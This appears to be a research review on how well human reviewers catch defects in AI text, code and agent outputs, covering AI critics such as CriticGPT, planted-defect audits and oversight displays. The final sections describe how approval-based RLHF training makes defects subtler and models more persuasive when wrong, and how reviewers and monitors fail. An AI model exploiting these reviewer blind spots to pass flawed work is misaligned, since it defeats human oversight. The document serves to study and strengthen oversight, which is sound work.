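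*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found a difference in the opposite direction. It compared how nine experienced radiologists had read mammograms in the clinic with how they later read the same mammograms in an enriched laboratory set. On average, they did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from each other there. The choice of cases could explain some of this, because a set with many cancers that these radiologists had caught in the clinic would favor their clinical readings. Evans and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing their cases first and then inserting the same cases into the clinic.

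Because the two studies disagree on the direction of the effect, nobody can apply a standard correction to a laboratory detection rate. Comparisons between reviewers may transfer better to actual work. *Successes and challenges in extracting information from DICOM image databases* reports some evidence that radiologists' scores on test sets are related to their clinical results. But if Gur and colleagues' finding also holds for AI review, a laboratory study will exaggerate how much reviewers differ at work.

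### Who made the mistake?

Reviewers also have expectations about whoever produced the work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already scored 5 out of 10, then gave their own score. The researchers randomized whether they attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The fair score was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the student's five answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was right.

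The outcome was the distance between the teacher's score and the fair score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| | Colleague's score | AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With a harsh score, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label in a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. With a lenient score, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. A separate test did find that the label's effect depended on whether the score was harsh or lenient.

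The label matters less than how much error remained under either one. Teachers were still off by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points, even though they had a list that marked every answer right or wrong and could have worked out the fair score by counting. Because the list already identified the wrong answers, the experiment measures willingness to overrule a score rather than the ability to notice a subtle defect. Each teacher also judged only one score, in an online survey, so the results can't show how teachers would respond to a wrong score after seeing a hundred correct ones.

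Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. Teachers' scores did vary with how they rated the grader's ability and responsibility, but they made these ratings after choosing their own score and may have been justifying it. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions.

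Radiologists responded more usefully to an AI label. In half of the readings in the mammogram study by Sossavi and colleagues, the second reader knew whether an AI or a radiologist had made the first reading. Learning that it was an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Overall, they were also about twice as likely to overturn an AI's error as a colleague's. Distrust may not fully explain this, because some of the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise. The second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

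Before their study, the radiologists had read a page on their AI's performance and common failures, while the teachers had only a label. This might explain why one group deferred to the AI and the other scrutinised it, but the studies differ in so many ways that this is only a guess. Researchers studying AI review should still tell all reviewers the same thing about who or what produced the outputs, or vary that information deliberately.

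### Planting known defects in real work

If people miss defects because they rarely see any, an organisation could show them more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of travellers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results are too low have to retrain. Research cited in the paper found that airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

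Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that planting works. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped. It interrupted a series of 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which had a target, with ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in the bursts had a target, and people received feedback on them. People then missed the rare targets only as often as common ones. False alarms rose, however, so d′ stayed about the same. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

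Becker and colleagues instead spread the planted targets through the work. Students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a T. The researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all had a T and gave feedback on those. Detection in the ordinary displays improved about as much as it did when the planted targets came in a burst, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or lower.

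In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this result. It showed that planting drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter they met most often, but didn't make them search more of the display. If this carries over to code, programmers who keep meeting planted refund errors will get better at checking refunds but may not get better at noticing that a program drops members from their second class. The planted defects should therefore cover many types, especially the rare ones that matter most.

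Adding more things to find is not enough. In one of the 2007 experiments, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more of whichever target was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same. Frequent spelling mistakes in an AI agent's work will probably not keep reviewers alert to wrong totals.

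Planting also takes time that could go to real work. To raise the share of defective outputs from 1% to 10%, a company has to add 100 planted outputs to every 1,000 real ones. To reach 50%, it has to add 980, which nearly doubles the reviewing. Chen and Howe tested whether planting is a better use of time than a second reader. In one condition, two people searched every image. In the other, only one did, and the time saved went to planted targets, which raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. With images meant to resemble tumours, planting raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate and left d′ about the same. Chen and Howe found no reason to recommend a clinical trial, though they tested only seven pairs of searchers.

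Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted items. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported noticing one, but each saw only about eight over nine months. A programmer who sees several a week has far more chances to learn what they look like, especially if they are the small, isolated changes that AI models tend to make when told to insert a bug. The detection rate for planted defects would then rise, but reviewers would miss natural defects as often as before. To check, a company could occasionally ask reviewers to guess which outputs were planted, and compare the types of defect they catch in planted outputs with those that customers later report.

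A planted defect must never reach a customer. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names, blocked them from official reports, and told radiologists about the test only if they tried to file an abnormal finding. A code review system would have to withdraw a planted program automatically as soon as the reviewer approved it, before anyone built on it.

With these precautions, planting defects also lets an organisation measure detection rates under working conditions, which a laboratory test can't do. However, it takes a while to learn much about one reviewer. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted defects, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from 56% to 94%.

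### Feedback, breaks and warnings

Feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Without feedback, the effect sometimes reverses, and people put more borderline items into a category as it becomes rare.

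Programmers who approve AI code usually learn about a missed defect weeks later, if at all. With so little feedback, rarity could have a weaker effect than in experiments with constant feedback, or reviewers might object to trivial things as serious defects become rarer. The mammogram results are a reason not to assume this, since radiologists in a screening service don't immediately learn whether each woman has cancer either.

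Feedback on planted items works differently because it shows people defects they have missed. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, planting helped even without feedback, but only for the letter that people saw often. With feedback, it also helped a little with the letter they saw rarely. In other experiments, falsely telling people that they had missed targets made them flag more items. An employer that did this for long would probably lose its reviewers' trust.

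The evidence on breaks is indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to drifting attention. Breaks might help if attention drifts because people are tired, but they would help less if it drifts because targets rarely appear.

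Warnings are the easiest remedy, but the case for them is weak. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the experiment with teachers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough and that they need to see how their own judgement is likely to fail. This is an opinion, since the experiment did not test warnings. The experts in the EduPanel study were given such a warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors, though nobody knows how many they would have missed without it. A general warning would probably lower reviewers' criterion for reporting a defect, which would raise both hits and false alarms.

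Becker and colleagues list several other ideas that have failed in image search: forcing people to wait before answering, showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, and presenting the image in two halves. The evidence on adding a second searcher is mixed. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present, did eliminate the effect, but it came back when another team then asked whether the chosen item really was a target.

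If airport screeners had to pick something in every bag, every bag would have to be searched. This method may be more practical for AI outputs. A reviewer could name the most doubtful part of each program, and a colleague or an automated test could examine just that part. The reviewer would never have to decide whether the program is free of defects, which is the decision that rarity seems to affect most.

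### Testing the effect on AI text and code

The experiments on rarity described here all used images or simple displays. Goulas and colleagues tested people's reactions to an AI label but did not vary how often the AI was wrong. Lijo varied the stated error rate, but the reviewers were AI models.

The shift in criterion is the finding most likely to carry over to AI outputs, because it appears with letters, baggage and medical images, and in professionals as well as students. The benefit of planting defects is less certain. People can learn what shape to look for from a planted T, but a programmer can't spot skipped refunds by their shape and would have to learn to run a particular test. One planted example might be enough to teach that lastingly, or it might not teach it at all.

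An experiment could settle much of this by having every reviewer check the same 20 defective and 20 clean programs. One group would see only these 40, so half of its programs would be defective. The other would see them scattered among 160 more clean programs, so 10% would be defective. At ten minutes per program, each reviewer in the second group would need about 33 hours, so short programs would be better. The researchers would compare the groups only on the 40 shared programs, using suspicion ratings to separate d′ from the criterion and recorded times to see which group gave up sooner. They could also tell half of each group the true share of defective programs at the start. If rarity affects people mainly through what they expect, the two groups should differ from the first few programs among reviewers who were told the share, and only gradually among the rest.

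## Whether AI assistance helps reviewers find defects

A company can also give its reviewers an AI critic, a model that reads each output first and points out what looks wrong. To measure whether this helps, researchers can run a fully crossed study, in which every reviewer checks every output in two sessions, with a gap between them and the critic available in only one. Half of the reviewers should start with the critic and half without it, because people improve with practice, which would otherwise make the second condition look better.

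*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* follows most of this design. Six radiologists judged 258 scans, knowing that about half showed cancer. At least two weeks later they judged the same scans in a new random order, this time with software that outlined the lesion and scored how likely it was to be malignant. For each scan they decided whether to recommend further tests and gave their own score, and the workstation recorded how long they took.

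| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.953 |
| Detection rate | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 36.0% | 28.4% |
| Median time per scan | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |

Only the changes in AUC and time were statistically significant. Every radiologist worked unaided first, so practice or memory could explain some of the gain. The researchers list this fixed order as a limitation. Some of them work for the company that makes the software.

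Individual radiologists changed in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. One with 17 years of experience went from finding 91% of cancers to 97%, but false alarms rose from 25% to 36%. Another, with one year of experience, went from 97% to 95%, and false alarms fell from 48% to 27%. For both, d′ rose only slightly, to about 2.2. What changed was mainly the criterion, as the more experienced radiologist became more willing to flag cancer and the less experienced one became less willing.

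The radiologists were more accurate overall with the software, but less accurate on the 33 scans it misclassified. On those scans, they were right in 45% of readings without it and 36% with it. On the other 225 scans, their accuracy rose from 84% to 91%.

A study also needs to score the assistant alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewer added anything. The ultrasound software was right on 87% of scans, slightly more than the radiologists who used it (84%), though percent correct is unfair to the radiologists because they accepted many false alarms in order to miss few cancers.

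### CriticGPT

The best-known test of an AI critic on language-model output is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. To create test material, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Nobody strictly enforced this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

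Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the programs and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

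If the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, some of the gap may reflect a difference in criterion (how readily a reviewer reports a bug) rather than ability. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. CriticGPT's critiques contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the contractors' did. The main tests used only programs with known bugs, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate for clean programs.

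The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft they could edit. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the contractors'. So most of the detection came from CriticGPT, and the contractors helped mainly by removing false comments.

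This comparison used natural bugs that a rater had already caught during ChatGPT's training. People found these more easily than the inserted bugs, so the result may not apply to subtle defects.

A check on ChatGPT's training data is weaker evidence than it seems that AI critiques help reviewers find defects. An early version of CriticGPT read answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down answers rated flawless by that much only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. There was also no reference standard to check the contractors' judgments against, so some of them may have accepted criticism that was persuasive but false.

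One experiment did have a reference standard. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to pick that one without running any code. Showing them an AI critique of each solution made no significant difference to the share of correct picks, a measure closely related to AUC. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find failures that were hard to recognise, while an early critic got one attempt at each. Critics are much stronger now, but the models that write the code are too.

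### Finding errors or following the AI?

People who do better with an AI than without it may simply be following a good AI. Anthropic's 2022 trial seemed to rule this out, because people working with an assistant also outperformed the assistant alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the trial's transcripts and suggests a less encouraging explanation for the results on exam questions. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and followed the assistant when they didn't.

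In a hypothetical test of 100 four-choice questions, a person knows 30 answers and guesses the rest, scoring about 48. An assistant gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person uses their own 30 answers and copies the assistant's other 70, they score about 76 without detecting any errors in the copied answers. If a better assistant also knows those 30 answers, the person adds nothing, because copying all 100 answers scores just as well.

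In the transcripts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct final answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, so sending more messages was not associated with better results. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people probably ask more about harder questions. The reading-comprehension task showed no such pattern. People there had too little time to read the story and could rarely have known the answer already, so the gains on that task need another explanation.

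Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. They recruited 192 people to answer four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely and then answered again. Participants knew the model was usually right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

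| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also saw the model argue for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

People who only talked to the model did significantly worse than the model itself. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports an exploratory finding that people who saw arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong. But they also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and they were not significantly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so the arguments may only have made them more sceptical.

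The main experiment, which gave people far more time, had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 got 75% right, so people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research.

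Experts looked at the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment therefore tested mediocre guidance, and better guidance might have helped.

More worryingly, doing research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This reasoning is partly sound. If a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence in an answer from 75% to 81%. But such a search should also sharply reduce confidence in the wrong answers it exposes. Averaged over all the wrong answers, on the log-odds scale that the researchers used, a careful reasoner with good evidence should therefore become less confident, not more.

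Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of bias from that of misleading web pages. A third group who researched the questions without seeing the answer would have made that possible.

### What to show the reviewer

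*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, warned in 2025 that raters shown a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. If seeing the AI's conclusion is part of the problem, an assistant could show reviewers its evidence without its conclusion.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested nine ways of presenting an AI's help to people judging whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. About 72 people worked under each condition, and another group worked unaided. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

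| Shown to the raters | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Opposing arguments for two verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

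Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but the harm they did when it was wrong cancelled much of the benefit. This happened even though the raters had read warnings that the AI could mislead them. The opposing arguments had twice as much text as any other form of help, and raters may have ignored them.

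The results for showing only evidence are promising but not strong. The overall p-value was 0.023, but with nine comparisons, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low would be roughly one in five even if none of the effects were real. The main results also give only the percentage of correct judgments, so they don't show how much of the gain came from catching more inaccurate sentences and how much from accepting more accurate ones.

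The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool judged 83% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75% in the first round. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate overall. A company that tested an assistant on new reviewers could keep using it after it had stopped helping.

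### Checking what an agent did

An agent that works through a website leaves a long record of its steps, so a reviewer needs a way to find the parts that matter. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people used an agent with an ordinary step-by-step record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

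The second study tried three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each summary, so the tasks could explain the difference. People's explanations for their misses are more informative. They said they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process looked reasonable.

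For the last study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary record, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks. Half of the answers were wrong. Counts worked out from the published averages give these results:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
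|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but only because people raised two fewer false alarms. They caught the same number of errors as before. With the new display, they were also more confident about the errors they missed (4.8) than about those they caught (4.2).

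These results are very uncertain because the study had only 12 people. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, the one for time includes no change, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. The display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have reassured people, which is a plausible reason for the extra confidence. A summary built from the agent's account can make checking quicker without giving the reviewer any independent evidence.

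### Advice or a second opinion

The AI can also judge the output separately, without the reviewer seeing its verdict. *Beyond AI advice* compares this method with ordinary AI advice. A person and an AI each judge a case alone, and if they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen either verdict decides.

The researchers simulated the method using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on topics such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. In all ten, the method was more accurate than advice and had a higher detection rate. Its accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher overall. The main drawback is that the second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases.

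The paper explains the difference with a simple model. Let p be a person's accuracy and q the AI's. When the two disagree, let h be the chance that a person accepts the AI's advice if it is right, and f the chance that they accept it if it is wrong. If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, the accuracies are

separate judgements: pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

advice: pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh

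Across the datasets, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.43, so people could barely tell good advice from bad. They also give a c of 0.63, so people were generally reluctant to change their minds. For a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the formulas give 83% accuracy for separate judgements and 75% for advice, so advice helps this person but leaves them less accurate than the AI alone.

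Reluctance helps when the AI is wrong. Advice was about 12 points more accurate than separate judgements in those cases, but about 10 points less accurate when the AI was right. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time. If both differences stayed the same for weaker AIs, advice would become the better method once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. A critic's accuracy could easily fall below that level when the defects are very subtle.

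For defect detection, the rule for combining verdicts also matters. Suppose a reviewer flags 50% of defective outputs and 10% of clean ones, an AI flags 60% and 20%, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 50% | 10% |
| AI alone | 60% | 20% |
| Second reviewer settles disagreements | 55% | 5% |
| Flag if either one flags | 80% | 28% |

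Having a second reviewer check the AI's flags mainly removes false alarms, and it catches fewer defects than the AI alone. Flagging an output when either the reviewer or the AI flags it catches far more defects but creates more follow-up work, so it makes sense when a missed defect would have serious consequences. No rule for combining their verdicts can catch a defect that both miss. If the 60% of defects that the AI catches included every defect the reviewer finds, flagging on either verdict would still catch only 60%.

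A cheaper approach uses people only where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict on all but 280 of 1,918 sentences, and settled those 280 by a majority vote of people. The combined verdicts were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also saw quoted evidence. Some of that last gain probably came from practice, since many of the raters had taken part before, and practised raters later reached 90.3% without the evidence. The researchers also chose the cut-off for "unsure" on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result. A bigger problem is that nobody checks the verdicts the AI is confident about, even when they are wrong.

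### How good does the critic have to be?

On an optimistic reading of these experiments, assistance raises detection when the critic is accurate, and critics keep improving. A more sceptical reading is that assistance moves the difficulty from judging the output to judging the critic, which people do badly. Both can be true of the same critic. Suppose it flags a share a of the defects, reviewers confirm a share r of those, and they find a share m of the defects that it misses. The aided detection rate is then

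a·r + (1 − a)·m

If we take m to be 39%, as in the mammography study in which the AI missed cancers, and assume that readers confirm 95% of the cancers an AI flags, the AI has to flag 57% of all cancers just to match the unaided 71%. An AI that flags 90% raises detection to 89%, and one that flags 40% lowers it to 61%. (This assumes that unaided readers would do equally well on the cancers the AI flags and those it misses.)

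So a critic can help reviewers find most defects and still make them more likely to miss the hardest ones. The optimistic reading is adequate for a company that mainly wants fewer defects overall, but the sceptical one matters more if a single rare defect could be disastrous, or if training would reward the model for defects that both the critic and the reviewer miss. A high r is also less reassuring than it looks, because reviewers who accept every comment confirm the invented defects along with the real ones.

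To find out which reading fits a particular critic, a reader study would need four kinds of output, each of which some reviewers judge with the critic and others without it:

| Output | What the critic does | What the comparison with unaided review measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | Names the defect | How much correct criticism raises detection |
| Defective | Fails to mention it | How much false reassurance lowers detection |
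| Clean | Invents a defect | How many false alarms the critic causes |
| Clean | Raises no objection | How many false alarms the critic prevents |

McAleese and colleagues included no clean programs in their main tests. Jain and colleagues grouped sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, which combines the first row with the last and the second with the third. With results for all four rows, a company could estimate the effect of AI assistance on its own reviews by weighting each row by how often it occurs there. It would have to repeat the study when the critic improves, because reviewers who rarely see a critic fail may check less carefully.

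## What happens as defects become harder to see

As AI systems improve, the mistakes that remain are often the ones that look like good work. If reviewers keep flagging 10% of clean outputs, and the two suspicion curves have equal widths, their results depend on d′ as follows:

| d′ | Detection rate | AUC | Share of all outputs flagged, if 10% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 0.92 | 17% |
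| 1 | 39% | 0.76 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.64 | 11% |
| 0 | 10% | 0.50 | 10% |

A company that tracks only its rejection rate would see the rate fall from 17% to 10% as the defects became invisible, just as it would if the AI stopped making defects.

### Detection against difficulty

To see how quickly detection falls, researchers can include several grades of subtlety in one study. Experts grade each defect beforehand, and the reviewers see all the grades mixed with the same clean outputs. If d′ falls by the same amount b with each grade S, the detection rate at that grade follows

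z(H) = z(F) + d₀ − b·S

where d₀ is what d′ would be at grade zero. The fit should again include terms for individual reviewers and defects.

The fitted curve is useful within the range tested and risky beyond it. Suppose a study covers grades 1 to 4, and d′ is 2.5 at the first and 1 at the last. It could fall in equal steps, or by the same proportion each time (with false alarms at 10% throughout):

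| Grade | Detection if d′ falls in equal steps | Detection if d′ falls in equal proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 76% | 71% |
| 3 | 59% | 53% |
| 4 (hardest tested) | 39% | 39% |
| 6 (not tested) | 10% | 23% |

With 20 defects per grade, nobody could use the results for grades 2 and 3 to tell these curves apart. But at grade 6, review is worthless under one curve and still catches more than a fifth of the defects under the other.

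Defects at different grades can also be hard to see for different reasons. A grade 4 defect may take a long search, while a grade 6 defect may depend on a fact that no reviewer knows, so they could never find it. The grades also leave out any defect that the experts who assign them can't see.

### Why more reviewers may not help

Adding reviewers compensates less for falling detection when some defects are much harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer finds half of the defects on average, and reviewers miss any given defect independently. If all defects are equally hard to find, five reviewers together miss about 3% of them. If each reviewer instead has a 90% chance of finding each defect in one half and a 10% chance of finding each defect in the other, the average is still 50%, but five reviewers together miss about 30%, nearly all of them hard ones. Reducing that to 3% would take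 27 reviewers.

Those figures count a defect as found if any reviewer flags it. If each reviewer also flags 10% of clean outputs at random, five reviewers together flag 41% of them. Requiring a majority to flag an output removes almost all of these false alarms, but the five then find only 50% of the defects, the same as one reviewer working alone.

The six silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment show how this could work with real programmers. If all six had been equally easy to fix, five programmers would all fail on about 8% of them. With the fix rates the study found, they would all fail on about 18%. Only 11 or 12 programmers attempted each defect, though, so chance makes the fix rates look more spread out than they are. A fully crossed study measures the overlap directly, because it records which defects all the reviewers missed.

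AI reviewers can all miss the same defect too. Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs that each broke a professional convention but looked like normal code, and had four AI models review each one five times. The models found the bugs in 57 of the 100 reviews. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and bug, all five reviews gave the same result, so asking the same model again almost never helped. All four models missed one bug in every review. It broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and all five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped values as the official ones.

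Tests written from the conventions caught all five bugs, but Zietsman knew where the bugs were when writing them. Two of the four models came from the same family, and five planted bugs are far too few to estimate how often models miss the same bugs. Zietsman cites a study of test generation in which AI models' errors clustered tightly while people's were widely spread. If that holds more generally, adding a second person would help more than adding a second model.

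### Training on approval

Training can make defects subtler even if nobody intends it, because approval rewards any output whose defects go unnoticed. Take a model whose outputs are 80% clean, 10% obviously defective and 10% subtly defective. Reviewers flag 90% of the obvious defects, but they flag only 10% of the subtly defective outputs, the same share as for clean ones. Suppose each round of training simply makes the model reproduce the mix of outputs that reviewers approved:

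| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously defective | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Subtly defective | 10% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Approved | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 18% | 11% |
| Escape rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Training reduces the share of defective outputs from 20% to 11%. But the escape rate stays the same, and the detection rate falls sharply even though the reviewers work as before. This can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone. A company that measured its reviewers only before the training would still believe they catch half of the defects, so it has to repeat the measurement on natural defects from each new version.

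This calculation assumes that subtly defective outputs look exactly as good as clean ones. If they look better, d′ is negative and training makes them more common.

### An experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second "reward model" that predicts the ratings. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because reviewers in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

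The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge the model's outputs from before and after training. For the stories, 35 reviewers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

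| Task and reward | Detection rate, before → after | Wrong judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% |
| Stories, general reward model | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% |

The detection rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. The paper reports the misses, which it calls false positives. Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. The reviewers did worse than chance on the stories with the task-specific reward.

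The programmers reviewing the code tried at least as hard after the model was trained, spending slightly longer on each program and writing slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed a reviewer's first test. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. The code was also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, which pushed reviewers to rely on tests instead of reading. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors after the model was trained (p = 0.049, in a test that treats the reviewers, but not the programs, as a sample).

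Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward model wasn't given the story at all. Because neither model had enough information to identify the right answer to most questions, training could reward little except persuasive arguments.

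Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while correctness fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer language model, accuracy was near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

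The original researchers defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes their response. They say cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories. They also say they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters with too little time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the researchers mentioned neither choice in the 2024 paper, although they presented their training as standard practice.

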